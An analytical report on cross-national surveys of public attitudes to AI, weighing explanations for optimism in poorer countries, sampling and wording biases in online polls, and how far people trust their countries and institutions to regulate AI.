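Lloyd's Register Foundation offers several explanations for why some people expect more from AI than others. Those based on internet access, religion, discrimination and education use individuals' answers, so an analyst can compare people who differ in one respect. But most of the published comparisons combine respondents from all countries. People without internet access live mostly in South Asia and Africa, so a gap between people online and offline may partly reflect differences between countries.

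In 2021, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. Education does not explain the gap. Among people with at most primary schooling, 34% expected AI to mostly help, rising to 43% among those with internet access. The foundation suggests that everyday use of digital assistants makes people more comfortable with AI.

A rough calculation can test how much internet access explains. If it were all that mattered, the percentage of people in a region who expect help would be 44u + 28(1 − u), where u is the share of people online. The table uses the share who had been online in the past 30 days to approximate u.

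| % of respondents, 2021 | Online in past 30 days | Predicted "mostly help" | Actual "mostly help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central/Western Africa | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Eastern Africa | 29 | 33 | 22 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 33 | 31 |
| Eastern Asia | 73 | 40 | 57 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 80 | 41 | 30 |
| Northern America | 93 | 43 | 33 |

The prediction holds for Southern Asia and for Central and Western Africa but fails badly elsewhere. Eastern Africa had slightly more people online than Central and Western Africa but was much more pessimistic. Latin America had more people online than Eastern Asia but barely half as many optimists. Internet access explains little of the difference between regions, though it may well make individuals more hopeful.

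The gap between religious and non-religious people is the same size. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to help and 34% expected it to harm. Among the rest, 48% expected help and 21% expected harm. The gap remained among people who had both internet access and a post-secondary education, where 47% of the religious and 64% of the non-religious expected help. The foundation thinks AI may make some people uneasy for theological reasons, but Gallup did not ask people why they answered as they did.

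East Asians were hopeful about AI, and only 17% of them called religion important. They make up a large share of the world's non-religious people, so part of the global gap between religious and non-religious people must be a gap between Eastern Asia and everywhere else. A comparison within one country avoids this problem. In the United States, 25% of religious people expected AI to help, compared with 43% of others, so religion does seem to matter there. But religion cannot explain the low figure in Eastern Africa, where only 22% expected AI to help. Even if everyone there were religious, the worldwide average for religious people would predict 32%.

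Worldwide, experience of discrimination makes hardly any difference to whether people think AI will help or harm. Among people who had faced discrimination over their race, skin colour or sex, 35% said help and 35% said harm, compared with 33% and 32% among everyone else. Those who had faced it were somewhat more likely to have an opinion. Gallup could not ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so these averages exclude those countries.

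The gap was much larger in some countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* lists 16 countries where the share expecting harm from AI was at least ten percentage points higher among people who had faced discrimination than among those who had not. They include South Africa, Mauritius, Morocco and Afghanistan. The shares were 26% and 14% in Norway, 26% and 15% in Denmark, and 21% and 11% in Sweden.

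Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. If a fifth of respondents in each country had faced discrimination, and each sample had about 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points in perhaps three or four of the 118 countries. The similar results in three neighbouring Scandinavian countries look real. The South African finding is plausible given the country's history, but it needs to be replicated.

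Education and occupation show less consistent patterns. In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned. These comparisons are within countries, so differences between countries do not affect them. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, executives and officials were the most hopeful occupational group, with 47% expecting help, against 35% of construction and manufacturing workers. But farmers, fishermen and other agricultural workers were the least fearful: 28% expected harm, 38% expected help and 17% didn't know. Factory workers may have been thinking of automation, which has replaced people in their trade for decades. A simpler explanation may be that many of the world's farmers live in East and Southeast Asia, where relatively few people expected harm, but the published figures do not split occupations by region.

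Having a young population, another common explanation for optimism in poorer countries, does not seem to account for the low concern about AI in Kenya, Nigeria or India. Poushter and colleagues found no significant difference in concern there between adults under 35 and those aged 50 and over. In most countries, the older group was more likely to be mainly concerned. In South Africa, for example, 35% of the older group were, compared with 26% of the younger group.

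### Which countries are hopeful

The other explanations rest only on country averages, and a pattern among countries may not hold among the people in them (the ecological fallacy). Within many of Pew's countries, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be excited about AI. But Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported that fear for the future tended to be higher in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The two findings are compatible, since a heavy user in Chicago may be more hopeful than her neighbour while Americans on average are more worried than Nigerians.

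Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones expected AI to do mostly harm, against 28% worldwide. The foundation concludes that financial security plays a role in attitudes to AI, but its evidence on individual finances concerns the theft of personal data. For AI it compares only groups of countries, which also differ in schooling, religion and much else, so economic prospects may not explain the gap.

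The claim assumes that countries that adopt a technology late are only its customers, so they get the disruption while the profits go to whoever built it. People who expect a machine to take their job, and who have little prospect of another, have good reason to be wary. This reasoning would fit the poll results for Eastern Africa in 2021, but it fits poorly with those for Africa as a whole in 2019 and for Nigeria and Ghana in 2026.

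Poverty does not make people suspicious of all new technology. In 2019, 43% of people in low-income countries thought that genetically modified food would mostly help, about twice the share in richer ones. Eastern Africa was the only region where more people expected such food to help (43%) than to harm (35%). Across 108 countries, support was higher where more people struggled to afford food and shelter (the correlation between support and how well people could meet those needs was −0.56). People seem to welcome a technology that solves a problem they have. Few East Africans could have named such a use for a thinking robot in 2021, but a Nigerian student or trader with a chatbot on her phone probably could in 2026. That might explain some of the new West African enthusiasm, though nobody has tested it.

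Trust in science may also help explain the differences between countries. In 2019, the foundation found that countries where fewer people trusted scientists had more people who expected AI to do harm, and the correlation was strong. This could mean that people who distrust scientists fear AI, or that something else, such as a history of bad government, lowers both trust and hope. An analyst could use the same data to check whether the people who distrust scientists within each country are also the ones who fear AI.

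Lastly, the foundation argues that people are more hopeful in countries that build AI because they expect to share in the wealth. South Korea, Japan, China and Germany were among its ten most positive countries in 2021, but so were Estonia and Iceland, which are not major AI developers. The United States is much stronger evidence against the theory. Americans were almost evenly split in 2021, with 32% expecting AI to help and 34% expecting harm, and by 2025 they were among the most worried people in Pew's survey. Building AI may help explain the mood in Eastern Asia, but it clearly doesn't explain the differences between countries by itself.

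Latin America fits none of these explanations well. In 2021 it had as many people online as the Middle East, and it is richer than most of Africa. Yet in 2019 it was the most fearful region in the world, with 49% expecting harm. In 2025 and 2026 Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans, so Brazil does not fit a division between a worried West and a hopeful rest of the world. Age matters far more in Brazil than in Africa. In 2025, 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35.

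## Why do online polls find more enthusiasm in poorer countries?

When Pew interviewed people at home in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in 2025, concern about AI outweighed excitement in all three countries. Yet press reports often describe the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, as optimistic about AI and the richer Global North as fearful of it. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*, for instance, reported that 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians thought AI mattered in their daily lives. Such reports mostly rely on online surveys.

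### Four surveys and their sponsors

The AI Monitor is Ipsos's own survey, and Ipsos has an interest in asking questions its corporate customers find useful. Ipsos (2025) asked adults in 30 countries whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI.

| % who agreed, spring 2025 | AI products make me excited | AI products make me nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Companies using AI will protect my data | AI will not discriminate |
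|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80 | 43 | 85 | 72 | 78 |
| South Korea | 69 | 40 | 67 | 39 | 52 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Mexico | 65 | 54 | 70 | 59 | 73 |
| South Africa | 61 | 47 | 64 | 59 | 71 |
| Brazil | 57 | 46 | 58 | 47 | 54 |
| United States | 38 | 64 | 42 | 33 | 37 |
| Great Britain | 37 | 61 | 43 | 33 | 38 |

Indonesians were about twice as likely as Americans to be excited about AI, and more than twice as likely to trust companies with their data. South Koreans were also excited, but few of them trusted companies with their data. South Africa was the only African country in the survey.

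Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, in September and October 2025. The survey was commissioned by Google, which sells AI models. On average, 66% of respondents had used an AI tool in the past year. They were evenly split on whether AI at work would create jobs and ultimately help workers or eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea expected AI to create jobs, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate them.

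Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne worked on the study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of employees in India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regularly used AI at work, compared with 58% across all countries. Trust in AI at work was similarly high in those five countries, but 40% to 48% in most of North America and Europe.

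The Future Investment Initiative (FII) Institute in Riyadh holds conferences for investors, and AI is one of its four main interests, so it benefits from findings that the South is hopeful and wants technology. Its *FII Priority Compass* (2025) reports on 61,316 online interviews, which Ipsos helped to conduct in 32 countries in August and September 2025. In the South, 71% said AI had improved their everyday life, against 47% in the North. The share was 86% in Nigeria, Kenya and China and 31% in France. People in the South were also more willing to trust AI with advice on savings (60% against 33%) and with a medical diagnosis (47% against 34%). But 53% of them called AI tools a threat to society, almost the same as in the North (55%).

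Ipsos was involved in three of these four surveys, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Nothing suggests that the sponsors altered any answers, and they published results they might not have wanted, such as the even split on jobs in Google's survey. They more likely influenced which questions were asked. Respondents to Google's survey had to choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation, with no option for rules that protect people. But respondents in rich and poor countries faced the same choice, and while a sponsor's wording can easily raise enthusiasm everywhere, it is harder to see how it would create a gap between countries.

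### The people missing from the samples

Ipsos's technical note for its 2025 survey, reprinted in Agency Reporter's *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025), lists 12 countries where respondents are "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent than the general population". These countries include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey. Ipsos advises reading their results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. It separately describes its Indian sample as representing the upper and middle classes in cities and towns.

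This warning applies to nearly all the enthusiastic countries. A majority was excited about AI in 13 of the 30 countries, and Ipsos considers only one of those 13 samples, South Korea's, representative of adults in general. On a simple average, 64% were excited in the 12 "connected" samples and 43% in the 17 representative ones. Some of that gap must be real, since Singapore is among the 12 and almost everyone there is online.

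The World Risk Poll gives a rough idea of how much online polls could overstate enthusiasm by missing people without internet access. Worldwide in 2021, 44% of people with internet access were hopeful, compared with 28% of those without it. If those rates held in a population where 29% were online, as in Eastern Africa, about 33% would be hopeful overall. An online poll would reach only those with access and report 44%, which is 11 points too high.

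The error from polling only people who are online is (1 − u)(a − b), where u is the share of people online, a is the hopeful share among them and b is the hopeful share among everyone else. If a and b differ by 16 points, the error is at most 16 points, and it falls to 8 when half the population is online. The gap between a and b may be larger or smaller in any one country.

However, leaving out people who are offline cannot fully explain the largest gaps. In FII Institute's survey, 86% of Kenyans felt positive about AI. If the same share of the 29% who were online felt positive, they would make up 25% of the whole population. Even if nobody offline felt positive, the total would still exceed the 22% of Eastern Africans who expected AI to help in 2021. The question, the year or the kind of internet user who joins a panel must therefore account for some of the difference.

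Panel members are probably keener on technology than other internet users. Some of Google's respondents came from "river sampling", which recruits people through links on websites they are visiting. In the United States, Ipsos used a panel with randomly chosen members, so differences between Americans and Nigerians in that survey may partly reflect how respondents were recruited.

The Nigerian respondents in Melbourne Business School's survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers found that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. This helps compare Nigerian graduates who are online with Dutch graduates who are online, but it doesn't show what Nigerian farmers who are offline think. The survey's figure of 80% for Indian employees is about five times Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age Indians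 who used generative AI in late 2025.

FII Institute acknowledges that its samples in 13 countries, including Ghana, India, Kenya and South Africa, do not represent their whole populations. Oddly, Nigeria is not on that list, although the Melbourne researchers found a skew there. FII Institute also says it left out all the least developed countries because so few people there are online, but it surveyed Senegal, which the United Nations counts as one. It still calls the survey a good approximation of world opinion. TechCabal repeated the Nigerian and Ghanaian figures without any of these cautions.

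In India, a change of sample may have raised the enthusiasm that Ipsos measured. In 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 Indians face to face and 400 online. In 2026, it interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the top class in the scheme that Indian marketers use to rank households, according to its India report (Ipsos, 2026). Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) reports that 79% were excited, up from 65%, and that 65% expected AI to improve the economy, up from 49%. Because the class, the method and the year all changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise is real. Suresh Ramalingam, the head of Ipsos India, said in the same press release that these were the views of a "higher socio economic class", though the headline refers only to Indians.

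Richer people may also have more reason to be pleased with AI. Across the 32 countries in Ipsos's 2026 survey, 70% of high-income workers said AI had saved them time at work, compared with 54% of low-income workers.

### The question and the year

Ipsos conducted its 2025 interviews over two weeks in March and April, while Pew's were still under way. Timing therefore can't explain why their results differ, but differences in question wording can.

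One way to compare the Ipsos and Pew polls is to take the share of people in Ipsos's figures who are excited and subtract the share who are nervous. People who are both cancel out, so the result is the share who are only excited minus the share who are only nervous. Pew's nearest equivalent is the share more excited than concerned minus the share more concerned than excited.

| Percentage points, early 2025 | Ipsos balance | Pew balance | Difference |
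|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | +37 | −18 | 55 |
| Brazil | +11 | −38 | 49 |
| Mexico | +11 | −22 | 33 |
| Japan | +17 | −12 | 29 |
| South Africa | +14 | −12 | 26 |
| South Korea | +29 | +6 | 23 |
| Argentina | −3 | −26 | 23 |
| United States | −26 | −40 | 14 |
| India | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Ipsos's balance is more positive than Pew's in every country. In Japan, South Korea and the United States, nearly everyone is online, so leaving out people who are offline can't be the main reason. Most of the 14-to-29-point difference in those countries probably comes from the wording. Ipsos asked about products and Pew about daily life, and Pew's "concerned" is broader than Ipsos's "nervous". A Japanese office worker may be concerned about what AI will do to junior jobs without feeling nervous about her translation software.

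Differences in wording alone seem to produce gaps as large as the 26 points in South Africa. The gaps in Indonesia and Brazil are much larger, and unrepresentative samples are the most likely cause of the part that wording doesn't explain. In India, where Ipsos did most of its interviews face to face that year, the two balances are almost equal.

The surveys also differ in how easily people could avoid answering. In India, 26% of people gave Pew no answer about their feelings, but only about 9% neither agreed nor disagreed with Ipsos's statement about excitement. In FII Institute's survey, the shares who agreed and disagreed add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they didn't know.

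People tend to be more positive about AI when asked about their own lives than when asked about society. On average across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2025, 38% expected AI to improve their own job and 16% expected it to make their job worse. For the national job market, 31% expected AI to make things better and 35% expected it to make things worse. In Gallup's test interviews, Lau and Nugroho found that some participants wanted to answer separately for themselves and for other people. FII Institute asked about everyday life, which tends to produce more positive answers.

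Google's question about jobs is another example. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to cause job losses, yet more than 60% had chosen the hopeful option in Google's survey only months earlier. Google offered two options, each combining a forecast about jobs with a judgment about whether workers would benefit in the end, so neither would have quite fit a South Korean who expected losses at first and gains later.

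Timing may matter more in comparisons with the 2021 World Risk Poll, which came before ChatGPT. Ipsos says attitudes moved suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and have changed little since. FII Institute found that the share of people who called AI tools important rose from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but its trends may be unreliable. The share of its respondents who thought their own lives were going in the right direction was 77% in 2022, 57% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 76% in 2025. Swings that large are probably due in part to changes in the sample.

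### Agreeing with everything

In 2025, Ipsos found that between 65% and 67% of Indian respondents agreed with each of nine statements about knowledge of AI, feelings about it, trust and disclosure. As many were nervous as excited, and as many trusted people not to discriminate as trusted AI. Among Americans, agreement with the same statements ranged from 33% to 79%. It's hard to believe that Indian opinion was so uniform on nine different matters. Many respondents may have agreed with whatever they heard, or interviewers may have hurried through the list. The online sample of 2026 gave more varied answers, from 63% who were nervous to 83% who wanted companies to disclose their use of AI.

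A simple model can separate a habit of agreeing from a real liking for AI. Suppose Indians have a more favourable view of AI than Americans, which raises excitement by d points and lowers nervousness by d points, and a stronger habit of agreeing, which raises both by h points. The gap between the two countries is then h + d for excitement and h − d for nervousness. These gaps were 27 points and 1 point, so h is 14 and d is 13. About half of India's extra excitement would then come from the habit of agreeing.

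For Indonesia, the same calculation gives a habit of 10.5 points and a real difference of 31.5 points. For South Africa, it gives a habit of 3 points and a real difference of 20, so acquiescence explains rather little in either country. The model probably overestimates acquiescence everywhere, because people who really do feel both excited and nervous also raise h.

FII Institute's survey points the same way. Southerners didn't agree more with gloomy statements, as they should have if they simply tended to agree more. In both the South and the North, 73% thought that big technology companies had too much power compared with governments, and slightly fewer Southerners thought those companies would put profit before safety (78% against 81%). Southerners were also less likely to think that AI-made disinformation could topple governments. These figures don't rule out a habit of agreeing, since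 Southerners' real worries could be much milder than their answers suggest.

### Reasons to think the optimism is real

Ipsos considers the economic outlook perhaps the most compelling explanation for enthusiasm, because the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where people expect it to improve the economy. This is a little circular, since expecting AI to bring growth is already a form of optimism about AI. On a broader measure from FII Institute, 58% of respondents in the South thought their country was going in the right direction, compared with 35% in the North. The shares ranged from 91% in China to 9% in France. People who have watched their country get richer may reasonably expect the next technology to help as well.

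General optimism doesn't explain the enthusiasm for AI in every country, though. Only 61% of Kenyans thought their own lives were on the right track, one of the lowest shares in the survey, yet Kenyans were among the most positive about AI. In Turkey, 25% thought the country was going in the right direction, but 67% told Ipsos that AI products excited them.

Age differences between countries explain less of the gap in enthusiasm than they seem to. In FII Institute's survey, 70% of people under 35 said that AI had improved their lives, compared with 42% of those over 65. But even if matching the South's age mix meant moving 30% of the North's respondents from the older group to the younger one, the North's overall figure would rise by only about 8 points, a third of the gap between North and South. Ipsos found no link between enthusiasm and a country's median age.

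Usefulness may matter more. In a 2026 Ipsos survey, 83% of the affluent Indians interviewed said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 62% of workers across all 32 countries. Where doctors and financial advisers are scarce or expensive, a free chatbot may also be the only advice a person can get. A shop owner in Accra who has no accountant stands to gain more from a chatbot than a Parisian who has an accountant. This might help explain why people in the Global South were so much more willing to trust AI with their savings.

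Pew's face-to-face polls in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India also found less concern about AI than in the United States, so that difference doesn't depend on online samples. But the finding that most people are excited does, since only a quarter of Nigerian adults told Pew in 2026 that they were mainly excited.

### What a side-by-side study would need

A study could determine how much each explanation matters by asking the same questions, in the same languages and weeks, of an online panel and a probability sample that includes people without internet access. Comparing people online and offline in the probability sample would measure coverage error, and comparing the sample's internet users with the panel members would measure self-selection. Researchers could also give a random half of each sample Pew's wording and the other half Ipsos's, reverse some statements to detect people who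 agree with everything, and let some respondents type their answers out of the interviewer's sight.

*Generative AI Adoption Tracker* (Garimella, 2026) comes closest to testing whether rural Indians are less hopeful about AI, but it can't show this because it measures use rather than attitudes. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University surveyed 1,795 working-age Indians. He recruited most of them through an online platform for paid tasks and added about 600 people in rural areas, whom interviewers met in person. Garimella weights the answers by age, gender and whether people live in a town, but still treats the results as an upper limit on use because the sample probably includes too many people who are likely to use AI.

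Telephone polls are a cheaper compromise, since they reach people who have a phone but no internet connection. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* (2025) lists telephone interviews in 19 of its 21 countries but web questionnaires in Germany and the United States, so its method also varies by country. An analyst could do part of the work without new interviews by using the World Risk Poll's data to replace the worldwide figures of 44% and 28% with separate ones for Kenya, Nigeria or India.

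## Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

People who like AI may still doubt that anyone will control it well, so pollsters ask about trust in regulators separately. Pew's 2025 survey asked how much people trusted the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and their own country to regulate AI "effectively", with answers ranging from "a lot" to "no trust at all". The table uses Poushter and colleagues' published figures and combines "a lot" with "some".

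| % with a lot of or some trust, early 2025 | Own country | EU | US | China | Not sure or refused (own country) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 | 6 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 | 10 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 | 12 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 15 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 | 18 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 | 13 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 17 |
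| United States | 44 | 43 | – | 13 | 9 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 20 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 23 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 5 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 | 12 |

Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI more than people in any other surveyed country trusted theirs, and 71% had "a lot" of trust. Fewer than half of Nigerians trusted Nigeria, but they were more likely than people in any other surveyed country to trust the United States, China and the EU. Only in Nigeria, Kenya and Greece did people trust their own country less than each of these three powers.

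Brazilians and Argentines had little trust in any of the four. In Brazil, between 45% and 48% distrusted each one. Argentines were more often undecided. When Pew asked them about the EU, 31% trusted it, 35% did not and 34% were not sure.

Indonesia was the only Southeast Asian country in Pew's survey. Ipsos covered more of the region in 2025, when it asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), 81% of respondents in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia did, compared with 54% on average. Malaysia also ranked near the top, and the United States came last at 31%. Ipsos's Indonesian sample is less representative than Pew's, but its result is close to Pew's 74%.

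Ipsos found much less trust than Pew in India and the United States. In Ipsos's survey, 65% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI, according to Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*, and the American figure was 13 points below Pew's. The wording probably explains part of the gap. Pew asked about the country, while Ipsos asked about the government, and an American who dislikes the president may still have some faith in the United States. Ipsos's Indian figure may also be weak evidence by itself, because its Indian respondents agreed so uniformly with other statements about AI that year.

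### What the answers measure

In India, 46% of adults told Pew they had heard at least a little about AI, and 89% trusted India to regulate it. At least 43% of adults therefore trusted India to regulate AI without having reported hearing of it. This includes people who did not answer the question about awareness. Without them, 35% of adults said they had heard nothing at all, and no more than 11% withheld their trust, so at least 24% had heard nothing about AI and still trusted India to regulate it. In Nigeria, at least 18% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI without having reported hearing of it.

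Some of these respondents must have had no real opinion about AI regulation, but their answers were not random. When Pew asked Indians whether they trusted the EU to regulate AI, 31% gave no answer, but only 6% gave no answer about India. People who have never heard of AI can't judge the rules for it, but they do have an opinion of India, and they probably gave the interviewer that opinion instead.

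Elsewhere, too, people seem more likely to trust a country to regulate AI if they view that country favourably. This was true of trust in the United States in every other country surveyed. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Turkish trust in China was 55% among people who viewed China favourably and 21% among those who viewed it unfavourably. In Indonesia and South Africa, where people viewed China more positively than the United States, more people also trusted China on AI. In India, which has a border dispute with China, only 27% trusted China on AI, and 41% had no trust in it at all.

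Poushter and colleagues report that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to do this, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In Brazil, 44% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 25% on the left. In Argentina, the figures were 40% and 26%.

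Support for the government can't fully explain India's result, because no Indian government has ever won the votes of close to 89% of adults. It may help explain South Africa's result. The country's coalition in 2025 included the African National Congress, the Democratic Alliance and several smaller parties, so supporters of parties that had opposed each other for decades were all represented in government.

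In 19 of 24 countries, Pew also found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. In Argentina, for example, 47% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 23% of the concerned group. Pew found no significant difference in the other five countries, which were India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Many respondents there may have been thinking about their country and not about AI, or they may have answered the question about excitement and concern too hastily for their answers to predict anything. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

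The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, found a similar link in its own survey. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about their government's use of AI. The link was stronger among individuals than among countries, and many people gave neutral answers or said they didn't know. Using AI in public services differs from regulating it, but people seem to judge both by what they already think of the state.

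The 89% figure suggests that an Indian regulator would start with plenty of goodwill. It doesn't show that people approve of any Indian policy on AI, or that the regulator would keep that goodwill after its first scandal.

### Trust in African institutions

Pew asked about whole countries, whereas Afrobarometer asks Africans about particular institutions and gets much less favourable results. In its ninth round of surveys, conducted in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023, an average of 47% of people trusted the courts "somewhat" or "a lot", 46% trusted the president, 46% the police and 37% parliament. Trust was highest in religious leaders (66%), followed by the army (61%) and traditional leaders (56%), according to Afrobarometer's *Across Africa, public trust in key institutions and leaders is weakening*.

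Trust in all 11 institutions and types of leader had fallen since 2011, including by 19 percentage points for parliaments, 16 for ruling parties, 12 for presidents and 10 for courts. In a longer series covering 16 countries, including Nigeria, average trust in presidents fell from 63% in 2005–06 to 52% in 2021–23, the lowest level in two decades, according to the news site Pluboard (2025).

An AI regulator would probably resemble an election commission more than a parliament. Both are specialised public bodies that are supposed to apply technical rules impartially, and both can disappoint powerful people. An election commission has the harder job because it announces who has lost. Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland (2026), in *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies*, report that in Round 10, in 2024 and 2025, 38% of Africans trusted their country's commission and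 57% did not. Trust was far above average in Tanzania (79%) and Senegal (69%). Nigeria (16%) was second lowest, above Comoros.

The table shows Pew's figures for three countries alongside Afrobarometer's. The free speech row comes from *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026), and the other Afrobarometer rows come from Malephane and colleagues.

| % of adults | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa | African average |
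|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew, 2025) | 46 | 54 | 64 | – |
| Trust the election commission | 16 | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Feel somewhat or completely free to say what they think | 50 | 73 | 66 | 65 |
| Think powerful people could find out how they voted | 42 | 29 | 44 | 28 |
| Feared violence or intimidation in the last election campaign | 23 | 36 | 12 | 19 |

In all three countries, far more people trusted their country to regulate AI than trusted the commission that runs their elections. The gap was 33 percentage points in South Africa, 30 in Nigeria and 18 in Kenya. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since Afrobarometer interviewed Nigerians and Kenyans in mid-2024 and South Africans in mid-2025. But the main reason is probably that people think of the nation when asked about "South Africa", whereas they judge the election commission on its record. Once an AI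 regulator exists and has a record of its own, people may judge it more like the commission.

Young and educated people are the most likely to have heard of AI, and they may be the hardest to win over. Across the continent, 63% of people with post-secondary education distrusted the election commission, compared with 50% of those with no formal schooling. Distrust was also higher in cities (62%) than in the countryside (53%), and among adults under 36 than among older people. The poorest were more distrustful than the well-off (61% against 47%), but they are less likely to be online.

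Neither Afrobarometer nor Pew shows whether a sceptical public would trust religious leaders to explain AI rules. Afrobarometer asked about trust in general, and Pew did not offer religious leaders as an option. A Nigerian who trusts her pastor's advice on marriage might not want it on facial recognition.

### How fear can inflate stated trust

Some of the trust that pollsters record may not be real. People who think the interviewer works for the government may say they trust the president because that seems the safest answer and refusing to reply could look like defiance.

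In *The autocratic trust bias* (2017), Marcus Tannenberg, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, tested this by comparing the answers of Afrobarometer respondents who thought the government had sent the interviewer with the answers of those who thought an independent organisation had. Interviewers introduce themselves as independent, but across five rounds of surveys in 36 countries, 53% of respondents thought the government had sent them and only 32% thought an independent organisation had.

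In Guinea in 2013, 56% of people who suspected the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted President Alpha Condé "a lot", compared with 31% of other respondents. In Ghana, which was much more democratic, the gap was 4 points.

To see whether this pattern held more widely, Tannenberg fitted a statistical model to more than 140,000 interviews. Leaving out the terms that allow for differences between countries, it has this form:

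log-odds of trusting "a lot" = a + b₁S + b₂D + b₃(S × D) + controls

S is 1 if the respondent thinks the government sent the interviewer and 0 if not. D is the country's score for electoral democracy, from 0 to 1. The controls include age, sex, education and poverty. The effect of suspicion (S) is b₁ + b₃D. If people inflate their answers out of fear, b₁ should be positive and b₃ negative, so the effect should be large in autocracies and close to zero in democracies.

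The results fitted this prediction. In less democratic countries, suspicious respondents reported more trust in the president or prime minister than others did, and the effect disappeared where the democracy score was above about 0.8. In the most autocratic countries, they also reported less trust in opposition parties, which a general tendency to be trusting or agreeable would not easily explain. In the larger and more recent rounds, suspicion made no difference to how much people trusted their neighbours or relatives. Tannenberg (2022), in *The autocratic bias*, repeated the test on more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries.

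Kenya shows how quickly fear can affect survey answers. In 2003 and 2005, suspicion had no significant effect on Kenyans' trust in the president. After the violence that followed the 2007 election, in which about 1,300 people died, suspicious Kenyans were 12 points more likely than others to say they trusted President Mwai Kibaki a lot. The effect was weaker in later survey rounds but did not disappear.

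The method has limits. People's beliefs about the interviewer were not randomly assigned, and supporters of a president may be more likely to suspect government involvement. Sudan, one of the most repressive countries in the sample, showed the reverse pattern, with suspicious people reporting less trust in President Omar al-Bashir. People who believe the survey is independent may also worry that someone will trace their answers. If so, the gap between the groups understates the problem. That worry is understandable in South Africa and Nigeria, where more than four in ten people think the powerful could find out how they voted in a secret ballot.

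If a share s of respondents suspect the government, and fear raises their stated trust by g points, the national figure is too high by s × g. In Guinea, the overall figure of 45% implies that about 56% of respondents were suspicious, so it would be about 14 points too high if fear accounts for the whole gap. If about half of Kenyan respondents were suspicious, a 12-point gap would add about 6 points to Kenya's figure.

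Pew did not ask people who they thought had sent the interviewer, so nobody can correct its AI figures for this bias. But fear probably accounts for only part of the Indian result. Even if every Indian respondent had suspected that the government sent the interviewer, and this had raised trust by 25 points, as in Guinea, the share with "a lot" of trust would fall from 71% to 46%, still the highest in the survey, ahead of Israel's 39%. The bias was smaller for the police and tax officials than for presidents, so people might be franker about a technical regulator than about their rulers.

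People also censor themselves in online surveys. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* describes a web survey in China that used list experiments to measure support for the regime. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to reveal an opinion. In the Chinese survey, people censored themselves on all four measures tested. In Russia, two studies that Tannenberg cites used the same technique and concluded that direct questions overstated support for Vladimir Putin by about 10 and 20 percentage points.

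Ipsos's high figures for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia might also partly reflect self-censorship. A list experiment about AI regulation could test this cheaply, but apparently nobody has run one.

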